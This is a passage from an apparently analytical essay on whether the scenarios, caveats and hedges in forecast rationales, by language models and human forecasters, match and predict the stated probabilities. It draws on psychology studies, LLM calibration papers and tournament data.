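Each term multiplies the probability of a scenario (its weight) by the chance of the event within that scenario. The total should equal the stated forecast. Here are two sets of weights for the same three scenarios:

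| Scenario | Chance of reopening in time | Weight, version A | Contribution | Weight, version B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work stays on schedule | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.810 |
| The crane operators strike | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.028 |
| Inspectors find cracks | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.841 |

A stated forecast of 85% is 26 percentage points too high for version A but almost exactly right for version B. If the rationale describes the scenarios without their weights, its wording could be the same in both versions, so counting scenarios can't show whether the rationale matches the stated probability.

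The test can find some contradictions even without the weights. The total is a weighted average, so in this example it must lie between 10% and 90%, and a stated 95% would be wrong whatever the weights. A stated 85% also limits how likely the strike and the cracks can be. If $w$ is the weight of "work stays on schedule", the total is highest when all the remaining weight goes to the strike, which gives

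$$0.9w + 0.4(1-w) \ge 0.85 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \ge 0.9$$

An 85% forecast therefore contradicts any rationale that gives the strike and the cracks a combined chance of more than 10%.

Real rationales rarely cover every possibility. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for staying on schedule, 0.3 for a strike and 0.1 for cracks, which leaves 0.1 for everything else. The described scenarios contribute 0.58 and the rest can add between 0 and 0.1, so the forecast should lie between 58% and 68%. Scenarios can also overlap, since a strike and cracks could both happen. If each has a 20% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 36%, not the 40% you would get by adding them.

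When a rationale gives the weights in words, the test becomes much looser. Take the sentence "The contractor will probably finish on time, in which case the bridge will almost certainly reopen by March, but otherwise it probably won't." Kent's table allows 63–87% for "probably", 87–99% for "almost certainly" and 20–40% for "probably not". The lowest and highest possible totals are

$$0.63 \times 0.87 + 0.37 \times 0.20 \approx 0.62 \qquad 0.87 \times 0.99 + 0.13 \times 0.40 \approx 0.91$$

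Forecasts of 65% and 90% would both pass, so with ordinary wording the test detects only large contradictions.

The coherence test compares the wording with the stated probability and does not use the outcome. If the scenarios imply 59% and the model states 85%, the test can't show which is the better forecast. To find out, a researcher could collect many such cases and measure how often the events happen. If they happen about 59% of the time, the prose contains information that the stated probability leaves out.

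### Writing down reasons against an answer

Describing a rival outcome could also change the forecast itself. In psychology, the classic evidence for this comes from Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*. They gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers first answered ten questions in the ordinary way and gave a probability from 50% to 100% that each answer was right. For another ten questions, they had to list all the reasons they could find for and against both answers before choosing. These are the results for the 68 people who used the scale properly:

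| Measure | Ordinary questions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Overconfidence fell by 6.3 points, but only 2.3 of those came from lower confidence. The other 4 came from more correct answers. That increase was not statistically significant on its own, so chance may explain part of the improvement.

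A second experiment, with 200 other volunteers, tried to find out which reasons mattered. People chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each:

| Reasons written | Overconfidence, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One for the answer | 9.8 → 9.4 points | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One against it | 7.4 → 5.2 points | 0.015 → 0.009 |
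| One of each | 6.7 → 5.7 points | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Koriat and colleagues conclude that only contrary reasons helped, because calibration error fell significantly only in the group that wrote only reasons against their answers. But the error fell by the same amount, 0.006, in the group that wrote one reason for and one against. The evidence that contrary reasons work only on their own is therefore weak, although another group of 44 people, who wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, did not improve either.

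The reasons themselves are more relevant to coding forecasts. In the first experiment, the volunteers rated the strength of every reason from 1 to 7, so Koriat and colleagues could compare the reasons with the stated confidence:

| Reasons | Correlation of their number with confidence | Correlation of their total strength with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| For the chosen answer | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Against the rejected answer | 0.17 | 0.37 |
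| For the rejected answer | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Against the chosen answer | −0.07 | 0.00 |

People's confidence depended on how good a case they had for their answer and hardly at all on the case against it. This is compatible with the effect of listing reasons, because having to think of objections may make people less confident in general, even though they still decide which answers to be surest of based on the supporting reasons.

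If models behave as people do, a prompt that asks for alternative scenarios could lower confidence across all forecasts, but the number of scenarios in a rationale would not help predict its stated probability. The strength of the case for the expected outcome would predict it better. However, these correlations are between people's reasons and their confidence in factual answers, not in forecasts.

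*Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) reports that later researchers had difficulty reproducing the benefit of listing reasons. Sieck and colleagues propose that people are overconfident because they settle on the more familiar answer and construct an explanation only for that one. In their two experiments, having people judge each answer separately, as if it were the only one offered, reduced overconfidence.

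Lawyers predicting the results of their own cases are a closer comparison to forecasters than people answering quiz questions are. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty (2010) asked some lawyers why they might not achieve their goals in a case, and their calibration did not improve. A forecaster may therefore describe how a forecast could fail without allowing for it in the stated probability.

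### Splitting one scenario into several

Describing a possibility in more detail can change its judged probability even when the detail adds no information. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explain this in *Support Theory* (1994), which treats people as judging descriptions of events, not the events themselves. If $s(A)$ is the support that a person finds for description $A$, and $B$ is the alternative, the judged probability of $A$ is

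$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

Suppose someone finds 8 units of support for "the bridge reopens in time" and 2 for "it stays shut", which gives reopening a probability of 80%. If the second outcome is instead described as "it stays shut because of a strike, cracks, a flood or something else", and the four causes have supports of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the total for staying shut rises to 3. The judged chance of reopening then falls to 8/11, or 73%, even though nothing about the bridge has changed. In Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people judged an event more likely when its description was split up, and less likely when the alternative was split up.

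A coherent forecaster's total probability would not change when a possibility is split into several scenarios. If a 20% chance of cracks consists of 12% for the northern piers and 8% for the southern ones, mentioning them separately leaves the total at 20%. Researchers can test a model by describing the same possibilities as one scenario in some runs and as several in others. If the average forecast changes, the number of scenarios affects the forecast and doesn't merely reflect it.

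Support theory also predicts that the judged chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and that inconsistencies appear only when people divide the possibilities more finely. But *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which even these pairs sometimes added up to more or less than 100%. A model that gives the bridge an 80% chance of reopening might therefore not give it a 20% chance of staying shut when asked separately.

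Philip Tetlock observed that political experts who worked through detailed scenarios tended to give too much probability to too many of them, so the chances of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. For example, someone might give three outcomes 60%, 40% and 30%. Dividing each by the total of 130% reduces the 60% forecast to 46%. Scenario training in a later forecasting tournament taught people to imagine more possibilities but also warned them against such totals.

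Imagining alternatives may therefore help a forecaster who is too sure of the expected outcome. But if a forecaster correctly gives an event a 2% chance, a vivid account of how it might happen could raise that to 6%. Metaculus's bots face this risk if models respond to scenarios as people do, because their prompt requires them to describe a scenario that ends in Yes, even for the most unlikely events.

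### When people see several scenarios

Many organisations plan with several scenarios, partly to prevent overconfidence in any single forecast. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, examined whether scenarios have this effect. Phadnis (2017) reports that their study and an earlier one by Paul Schoemaker reached opposite conclusions about how scenarios affect confidence. In a literature review, Phadnis found only three experiments on how scenario planning affects managerial judgement, all with students as participants.

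Uncertainty, meaning how many values seem possible, is easily confused with confidence that a particular prediction is right. Someone who reads about a possible strike might widen the expected reopening period from "10 to 20 February" to "5 February to 10 March". They would then be more uncertain about the date but may reasonably be more confident that the period contains it. In one series of four experiments, additional information increased both uncertainty and confidence.

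Seeing a second scenario can even make people more confident in the first. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people made forecasts from a best-case or worst-case scenario, and some also saw the opposite scenario. Those who saw both made more extreme forecasts in the direction of the original scenario and were more confident in them. In another experiment, people planning production tended to focus on the scenario that matched the latest data and discount the opposing one. These experiments used numerical forecasts instead of yes/no questions, but they show why a balanced pair of scenarios is not a reliable sign of a cautious forecast.

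### Alternatives in a model's reasoning

Experiments on language models can go further, because researchers can edit the text a model has written and see how its confidence changes. Many models now write a long passage of reasoning, often hidden from users, before they answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six such models with versions that don't reason at length, on six sets of questions with known answers. The reasoning models were better calibrated by every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. But the results for two models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places on all six sets. One model's figures may have been copied from the other's by mistake, which would leave fewer independent comparisons.

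Yoon and colleagues edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to find out which parts mattered. In one version, GPT-4.1 removed hedges such as "maybe" and "I think". In another, it removed the passages where the model explored alternatives or backtracked, leaving only text that directly supported the final answer. R1-Distill-Qwen then read the edited reasoning and gave an answer and a confidence. The table shows results for two factual question sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA. Lower calibration error and higher discrimination are better.

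| Reasoning supplied | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 / 0.20 | 0.78 / 0.75 |
| Hedges removed | 0.11 / 0.26 | 0.84 / 0.78 |
| Alternatives and backtracking removed | 0.16 / 0.34 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| No reasoning | 0.15 / 0.36 | 0.69 / 0.62 |

Removing the alternatives harmed the model's confidence estimates more than removing the hedges did. Without the hedges, the model was more overconfident, but it still gave 95% confidence to answers that were mostly correct and 65% to answers that were mostly wrong. Without the alternatives, calibration error was about as high as with no reasoning, and discrimination also fell. Accuracy hardly changed, so the larger calibration error must come from the stated confidence.

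This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the text themselves. But besides deleting alternatives, the edit turned an open-ended investigation into a one-sided argument. A person who read only the arguments for an answer would probably also become too sure of it.

The experiment also doesn't show that more alternatives mean lower confidence. In a published example, the model correctly answers "Cleisthenes" throughout its reasoning. Its confidence drops when it considers Pericles and rises again when it rejects him. The final confidence depends on whether an alternative still seems possible at the end, so a reader who counted Pericles as a sign of doubt would get the direction of the effect wrong.

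Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested whether one model could infer another's confidence from its reasoning. They gave the same R1 model 270 questions about facts and mathematics. When R1 answered without reasoning, its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (discrimination 0.56). They also had R1 reason before answering, then gave GPT-4o mini that reasoning without the final answer or confidence and had it predict both. After about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, discrimination was 0.85 for R1's stated confidence and 0.84 for GPT-4o mini's estimate.

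The matching scores are weaker evidence than they appear for Podolak and Verma's conclusion that the text contains almost all the information behind the stated confidence. Two measures can be equally good at detecting errors while detecting different ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of estimates was only 0.57, so the two models often rated different answers as doubtful. GPT-4o mini's estimates may also partly reflect its own knowledge of some answers instead of the doubts in the text.

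They also argue that the model has no internal confidence to report until it has written out the alternatives. But repeated short answers, given without reasoning, separated right from wrong with a discrimination of 0.88, so the model's answers contained information about its reliability before it reasoned, even though its stated confidence didn't reflect it.

Podolak and Verma found large improvements as they lengthened models' reasoning, while Yoon and colleagues found that forcing models to continue reasoning did not reliably improve calibration. These results probably differ mainly because Podolak and Verma started with no reasoning, whereas Yoon and colleagues extended reasoning that the models had already finished. Once a model has considered the serious alternatives, more text may add little.

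Both studies used factual questions and examined the hidden reasoning that precedes an answer, not the rationale a forecaster publishes. A published rationale may leave out alternatives the model considered, or include some only because the prompt required them. When Dai and colleagues gave their calibrator the rationales of real forecasts, its accuracy barely changed. Good results from hidden reasoning may therefore not carry over to published rationales.

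### Prompts that ask for scenarios

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested prompts on actual forecasts. They gave 100 yes/no questions from ForecastBench to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two Claude 3.5 models. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 others added an instruction. Three of these are especially relevant:

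- The scenario prompt had the model imagine different scenarios in which the event does or does not happen and consider how they affect the prediction.
- The premortem prompt had it imagine that a year had passed and explain first how the event came about and then what prevented it.
- The uncertainty-source prompt concerned explicit sources of uncertainty.

The table compares them with some of the other prompts. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement on the control.

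| Prompt | Average distance from 50%, in points | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.4 | n/a |
| Uncertainty sources | 14.2 | −0.005 |
| Scenarios | 14.7 | −0.007 |
| Pros and cons | 15.2 | −0.009 |
| Premortem | 15.4 | −0.008 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 17.2 | −0.011 |
| Five candidate answers, then choose one | 17.5 | +0.033 |
| Bayesian updating | 19.9 | +0.030 |

Asking for scenarios or uncertainties produced forecasts 0.8 to 2 points further from 50% than the control prompt did. But the control prompt didn't ask for any reasoning, so it is a poor baseline for the effect of mentioning alternatives. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the scenario, premortem and uncertainty-source prompts produced forecasts 1.8 to 3 points closer to 50%. Reasoning in general may move forecasts further from 50%, and considering alternatives may limit that effect. Schoenegger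 and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

None of the three prompts clearly improved accuracy. In a simpler analysis, the benefits of the scenario and premortem prompts were statistically significant (p = 0.027 and 0.019) before correction for the number of prompts tested, but not after. The study could have missed a modest effect. For the premortem, the 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of about 0.019 to a deterioration of about 0.003.

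The premortem prompt was also a poor fit for the questions because it had the model look back from a year ahead, while the questions resolved within weeks. Explaining how something happens within a year does little to show whether it will happen by 15 December. The models also had no news to draw on and scored between 0.208 and 0.227, not much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Current systems that search for information might gain more from scenarios, or less if they already consider them without being told to.

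After the correction, only the last two prompts in the table significantly affected accuracy, and both made forecasts worse. One of them had the model generate five answers and select the most promising. Selecting one answer discards the uncertainty that the others represent. If the five answers were 30%, 45%, 60%, 70% and 90%, choosing the last would give 90%, while averaging them would give 59%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest instead that the models did worse because they had trouble proposing and evaluating competing predictions at the same time.

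A second study tested combinations of prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Combining the scenario and premortem prompts did not significantly change the Brier score (+0.004). Only a prompt written by superforecasters made a significant difference, raising the score by 0.023. This prompt had the model think of two or three related statements, estimate new odds for the event assuming each was true, and then give final odds.

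This prompt resembles the coherence test but omits some of the numbers the test needs. For a single related statement $S$, the forecast should be

$$P(E) = P(S)\,P(E \mid S) + P(\text{not } S)\,P(E \mid \text{not } S)$$

The prompt has the model estimate $P(E \mid S)$, but not the probability of $S$ or the chance of the event if $S$ is false. Suppose the bridge has a 10% chance of reopening on time if inspectors find cracks and an 88% chance if they don't. The forecast should be about 80% if the probability of finding cracks is 10%, but about 57% if it is 40%. The 10% chance of reopening with cracks is therefore not enough to work out how far to lower the forecast. The missing probabilities may be one reason for the poor results, although the study didn't test this.

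Schoenegger and colleagues measured how the prompts changed the forecasts, but not whether the scenarios in the models' responses matched the stated probabilities. Checking this would require the probability of each scenario and the probability of the event within it. A model that gives these figures in the same response as its forecast could adjust them to match, so it should give the forecast in a separate run.

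## Caveats and stated unknowns

The bridge forecast mentions that the city has not published the January load test, but gives neither the probability of a bad result nor how far one would lower the 80%. Most caveats and stated unknowns leave out both figures. The stated probability still limits what these figures can be, because a forecast near 0% or 100% can't depend heavily on an unknown that could easily turn out either way.

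### What the forecaster is missing

Unknowns differ in who could resolve them and when:

| What is missing | Example from a bridge forecast | How to resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| An existing fact | "The city has not published the January load test" | Obtain the result |
| A future event | "The crane operators vote on a strike on 10 February" | Wait |
| The meaning of the resolution rules | "The question does not say whether opening one lane counts" | Ask whoever wrote the question |
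| The model's knowledge after its training cutoff | "My information ends in November, so I may have missed a winter shutdown" | Search the news |

Caveats fit the same table, since "that assumes the crane operators do not strike again" also names a future event.

Some statements fit two rows. For example, a model without a search tool may lack yesterday's share price, which is an existing fact and also postdates its training cutoff. A coder can settle such cases by checking whether the fact was public when the forecast was made. If it was, the model lacks public information, and a reader who has seen the news can correct the forecast. If it wasn't, most readers lack the fact too. Both gaps lower the strength of evidence, whereas the result of a future vote may be unknown even after all possible research.

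Unclear resolution rules are different because they create doubt about what the question means rather than about what will happen. A bus company that needs both lanes open can ignore the ambiguity and use the probability that both will open.

### Specific and stock statements

A statement is specific if it would make little sense in a forecast about something else, such as "The city has not published the January load test" in a forecast about a bridge. It is stock if it would fit any forecast, such as "unexpected events could change the outcome." Some statements fall in between. "Construction projects often run late" fits many questions about building work but none about elections.

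If a model adds the same caveat to every forecast, readers can learn nothing from it about any particular one, because the caveat is equally true whether the stated probability is 55% or 99%.

Stock caveats sometimes come from the prompt. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) had models give a probability and then consider anything else that might affect it. Their prompt includes two sample passages for this last step. One mentions "corporate restructuring, internal conflicts, or external pressures", which would fit almost any question about a company's leadership. The other gives "unexpected events can always intervene" as the reason for a confidence of 0.85. The prompt labels this second passage as the wrong format, apparently because it repeats the instructions and not because the caveat is empty. The tested models didn't write these passages as forecasts, so the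 passages don't show how models write without such examples.

The sample in the correct format also sets a bad example by giving the absence of recent news as a reason for more confidence. In half of the experiment the models had no access to news, so they would have seen none even if there had been major news about the company.

### The averaging rule

A specific unknown has consequences for the forecast that contains it. Suppose a model is forecasting whether a merger will close by June, and a court is equally likely to rule for or against it. The model would move to 0.9 after a favourable ruling and to 0.3 after an unfavourable one. Its forecast today should be

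$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$$

This is the coherence test for scenarios, applied over time. Today's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts expected after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is.

Suppose a model forecasts 0.7 before a ruling, but its forecasts after the possible rulings average 0.6, weighted by the probability of each ruling. Its forecast before the ruling should then be 0.6 as well. Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts a martingale if each forecast equals the expected value of the next.

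The rule limits how bad the bad news can be. Suppose an unfavourable answer has probability $q$ and would lower the forecast from $p$ to $l$. After a favourable answer, the forecast can't exceed 1, so

$$p \le q\,l + (1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad l \ge 1 - \frac{1-p}{q}$$

With $p$ = 0.95 and $q$ = 0.5, $l$ must be at least 0.90. A forecast of 0.95 therefore can't contain a 50/50 unknown that would take it below 0.90. The table gives the lowest possible forecast after the unfavourable answer:

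| Forecast today | Bad news 10% likely | Bad news 25% likely | Bad news 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Low forecasts have the mirror-image limit. A forecast of 0.05 can't contain a 50/50 unknown that would raise it above 0.10.

A related result covers all the unknowns together. If a coherent forecaster keeps updating until the outcome is known, the expected squares of the changes $\Delta p$ add up to the variance of the outcome:

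$$\sum E\left[(\Delta p)^2\right] = p(1-p)$$

A 50/50 unknown that moves the forecast by 5 points either way accounts for 0.05², or 0.0025, of variance. A 50% forecast has a total variance of 0.25, enough for 100 such changes on average, while a 95% forecast has 0.0475, enough for 19. Forecasts further from 50% therefore have less room for important unknowns, but they can still contain many that are unimportant or unlikely to count against the expected outcome, which a count that ignores size would miss.

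The averaging rule also gives the correction for a forecast that leaves out an unknown. If 80% is the probability only for the case where the bridge passed its load test, the model should lower it by the probability of a failure multiplied by the number of percentage points a failure would take off.

### Unknowns in three published forecasts

Karkar and Chopra tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 questions from prediction markets, once without news and once with up to ten news excerpts. They reprint three pairs of full responses:

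| Question | Main unknown in the response without news | Forecast without news | Forecast with news | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the S&P 500 share index be above 6,050 on 13 June? | The index's level two days earlier | 34% | 54% | No |
| Will tariffs on China exceed 150% by the end of June? | Whether duties on single products count | 12% | 42% | No |
| Will MATS applications open in March? | Which organisation "MATS" is | 58% | 35% | Yes |

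These unknowns are all specific. Karkar and Chopra chose the examples to illustrate how news can mislead a model, so the examples can't show how often models write this way.

The share index forecast depends on an unknown, the index's starting level. The response gives a chance of about 10% if the index starts at 5,800, 25% to 40% if it starts between 5,900 and 5,980, and 50% to 65% if it has already reached 6,000. With weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter, the midpoints of these figures average 33%, close to the stated 34%. This is a weak check because the response gives no weights. It only describes a start below 6,000 as more likely than one above it, which would also be compatible with forecasts from 10% to about 52%.

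The news then gave the missing index level, which was near 6,000. The new forecast was 54%, within the range that the earlier response had given for that level. Karkar and Chopra present the change as an example of recency bias, in which a model gives too much weight to the latest news. But a forecaster who followed the averaging rule perfectly could have made the same change, and one wrong outcome at 54% is poor evidence of bias.

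The tariff forecast is less informative about its unknown. The response includes a warning that the probability "should be higher" if duties on single products count, but no figure. If the event were 80% likely under that reading of the rules, an overall forecast of 12% would imply at most a 15% chance (0.12/0.8) that the reading is correct. The forecast may reflect a chance that low, or it may mention the ambiguity without accounting for it.

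The response without news also omitted the most important unknown, which was whether the tariff rate had changed since the model's training. It listed several ways a 150% tariff might come about, but according to the news excerpts, US tariffs on China had already risen to as much as 145%, so they needed to rise only a little further. A rationale can therefore include several sensible unknowns and still omit the one that would move the forecast by 30 points.

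In the MATS example, the forecast made without news treated MATS as an academic programme but included a caveat that the name was ambiguous. The news excerpts led the model to misidentify MATS as the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the forecast fell from 58% to 35%.

Five of the six responses give a probability both before and after the step that asks for further considerations. The two figures differ by 0, 1, 0, 0 and 5 points, although many of the caveats appear in this step. Such small changes are correct if the models had already allowed for the unknowns, but they would also occur if the caveats had no effect on the forecasts.

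DeepSeek-R1 often gave only an answer and a confidence, despite instructions to write out its reasoning. A coder should record such a response as having no rationale, rather than as stating no unknowns.

Models may rarely mention gaps in a question unless the prompt draws attention to them. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, then repeated each with a key detail removed. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. Only 27 of their 471 answers (5.7%) mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption. The models were told to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged such remarks. Karkar and Chopra's prompt, by contrast, had the models rephrase and expand each question before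 forecasting, which probably helped them identify ambiguities.

### Whether unknowns matter to the forecast

Researchers could test whether a named unknown matters by supplying each possible answer in a separate run. If the bridge forecast depends on the load test, a pass should raise it, a fail should lower it, and the average should match the original. The size of the changes matters as well as the average, because a model that ignored the test would stay at 80% in both runs and satisfy the averaging rule, even though the unknown it named had no effect on its forecast.

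In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used the averaging rule as one of ten checks on older models. They asked in separate queries for the probability of an event, the probability of a related event, and the probability of the original event both if the related one happens and if it doesn't. Across the ten checks combined, more consistent models had better Brier scores. But a system that made forecasts more consistent on chosen checks did not make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues generated the related events themselves, so their check doesn't show whether the unknowns in a model's own rationale affect its forecast.

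The study *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* tested how forecasts respond to actual news, using 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and headlines. To find relevant news, the researchers looked for new comments by forecasters on the site and chose the most similar article from the preceding week. They then compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the human crowd's.

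The models' forecasts moved too little after news. When the researchers compared the models' confidence before and after the news, the direction of change (up, down or none) matched the crowd's in only 21% to 35% of cases. Random guessing among the three would match in 33%. When the researchers asked the models directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best model matched the crowd in 49% of cases. Models may therefore recognise what news implies without changing their probability to match.

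The method may explain part of the poor result. The models gave ratings from 1 to 10, so rounding could easily hide a rise from 62% to 65%, yet the study counted even tiny changes in the crowd's forecast as movement. The paper also describes the crowd's figure as the probability of the correct outcome and the model's as the probability of Yes. Unless the researchers converted one into the other, shifts in the same direction would count as disagreement whenever a question resolved No. The models had only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the study is weak evidence about current systems. It is also only indirect evidence about stated unknowns, because the headlines did not necessarily concern anything a model would have named as an unknown.

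Reasoning can change a forecast even without news. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a second model judge how strongly a response leaned towards a claim at the beginning and end of its reasoning. They then fitted the line

$$b_{\text{end}} - b_{\text{start}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,b_{\text{start}}$$

where $b$ is the judged belief. If the averaging rule holds, $\beta_1$ is zero on average, because nobody can predict a change from the starting belief. A value of 0.1 would mean that a belief starting 50 points higher than another tends to rise by 5 points more. He and colleagues found positive values in forecasting and elsewhere, so models tended to move further towards whatever they already favoured. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same rule to a series of answers from one model, which should not drift in a predictable direction.

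He and colleagues also found that higher values went with worse Brier scores, which suggests that the reasoning often made the models overconfident, although a positive value alone could mean that reasoning corrected first impressions that were too cautious. So a rationale might list several unknowns while its overall argument moves towards the initial answer.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, examined whether reasoning models report low confidence when they can't answer a factual question correctly. The four models, all from late 2024 or early 2025, often reported confidence above 85% in wrong answers. On questions they got wrong however long they reasoned, more reasoning made them more overconfident, and calibration error rose by about 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

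In another experiment by Mei and colleagues, a fresh copy of the model read the original reasoning and gave a new confidence in the answer. When told to look for flaws in the reasoning, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. The study compared stated confidence with correctness and did not classify the models' wording, so a model could have described a serious flaw and still reported 95%. In actual forecasts, Schoenegger and colleagues' prompt about sources of uncertainty did not clearly improve accuracy.

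### Caveats by reflex

Some users believe that recent models add caveats whether or not the subject calls for them. *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models* (Horn, 2026), a short LessWrong post from November, describes this as a tic in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Horn suggests that the models may be avoiding flattery, imitating sophisticated writers, or repeating what training rewarded. The post quotes one sentence, in which Claude Opus 5.5 calls a claim literally wrong but a weaker version plausible. It doesn't count how often models add such caveats, and a user is more likely to remember an irritating caveat than an answer without one.

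Such observations are useful for choosing what to measure, but they often turn out to be false. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested automated methods that look for patterns in a model's behaviour. Without a proper statistical check, about 40% to 95% of the patterns the methods reported were false.

The reflex claim is that caveats are frequent and have little to do with need. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose measuring these separately, as the share of responses that contain a pattern and the share in which it is unwarranted. Suppose half of a set of questions call for a caveat. A model that adds one to 82% of those questions and 80% of the others uses caveats in 81% of its responses, and they are unwarranted in 40%. Another model might add them to 82% and 10%, which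 gives 46% and 5%. Only the first model's caveats look like a reflex, because it adds them almost as often when they aren't needed.

Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models. Existing counts can also combine different kinds of hedge. *Jagged Judges* (2026) instructs a judge model to label opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats all as "hedged", so a response that names a missing load test and one that warns of unexpected events could both get the same label.

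The available measurements support only half of Horn's claim. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite earlier research in which models used little hedging language. Hedging was also far from constant in Sadi and colleagues' study, where only 8% of correct answers to clear questions contained a hedge. But hedges had little to do with missing information. They appeared in 27% of wrong answers when the question lacked a key detail and 22% when it didn't, a difference that chance could explain. The study tested short answers from open-weight models, whereas Horn was describing conversations with other systems. It also put words such as "likely" and "generally" in a milder category instead of counting them as hedges.

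Even a caveat that appears in every forecast can be true and useful. Someone unused to probabilities may read 85% as a promise, and "unexpected events could change the outcome" reminds them that it isn't. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional phrase can help orient readers. But "about one in seven forecasts like this should turn out wrong" would help a novice more, because it explains the number. Readers who see the same caveat in every forecast may also learn to skip caveats, including the sentence that mentions the load test.

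Sadi and colleagues tested models with 50 safety questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. The models were no less likely to include a safety warning when the user claimed to be a physician or a pharmacology researcher. If models added caveats to help novices, we might expect them to omit the warnings for experts. The models may be including warnings by reflex, but doing so could also be sensible, since a model can't check the user's claim and an unnecessary warning does an expert little harm. Warnings about dangerous chemicals are also a poor guide to caveats in forecasts, where a stock sentence does harm mainly by drawing attention away from a specific one.

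## What the wording of human forecasts reveals about accuracy

Human forecasting tournaments have produced tens of thousands of rationales, each with a probability and a known outcome. Researchers have mainly used them to find out which writing habits go with accurate forecasts. Hardly any of this work compares the wording with the stated probability, and nearly all the writers are human. The results are therefore more useful for deciding what to measure in model forecasts than for predicting what those measurements would show.

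### Skilled forecasters and accurate forecasts

In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied 55,099 forecasts with written justifications by 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. They standardised the Brier scores within each question so that nobody could gain by choosing easy questions, and compared the 500 best forecasters with the 500 worst. A neural network built to detect hedging labelled each sentence as certain or uncertain.

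The best forecasters expressed uncertainty in a larger share of their sentences than less skilled forecasters did, and they used more tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps". Both differences were still significant after correcting for the number of tests. In a simple classifier trained to tell the two groups apart by their three-word phrases, "it seems unlikely" and "it is likely" were among the strongest signs of skill, while "it will be" and "there will be" were among the strongest signs of a lack of it.

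The relationship reversed in Zong and colleagues' second dataset, 16,044 notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted companies' earnings per share. To compare forecasts by the same person, they measured each error against the analyst's own average. The 4,000 most accurate forecasts contained fewer uncertain sentences than the 4,000 least accurate (p < 0.01).

Both results can be true at once, as two invented analysts show:

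| Forecast | Uncertain sentences | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, familiar companies | 20% | 5% |
| Dana, unfamiliar companies | 40% | 15% |
| Eli, familiar companies | 5% | 20% |
| Eli, unfamiliar companies | 15% | 30% |

Dana hedges more than Eli and is more accurate. But each of them makes larger errors in the forecasts that they hedge more.

Zong and colleagues proposed this explanation and tested it by checking whether analysts who hedged more made smaller errors on average. The correlation between hedging and error was −0.24, which is consistent with the explanation, but with only 19 analysts, a correlation that size would often occur by chance. The calculation also didn't account for some companies being harder to predict. The two datasets differ in subject, type of forecast and writing style, so the reversal may have another cause.

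The comparison within each analyst is more relevant to someone reading many forecasts from one model, because it concerns which of a writer's forecasts to trust. The comparison between people could at most help someone choose between models. Neither comparison shows whether hedging adds information to a stated probability, because the analysts gave earnings figures without probabilities and the website study didn't compare forecasts that had the same probability.

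### Comparison classes and competing arguments

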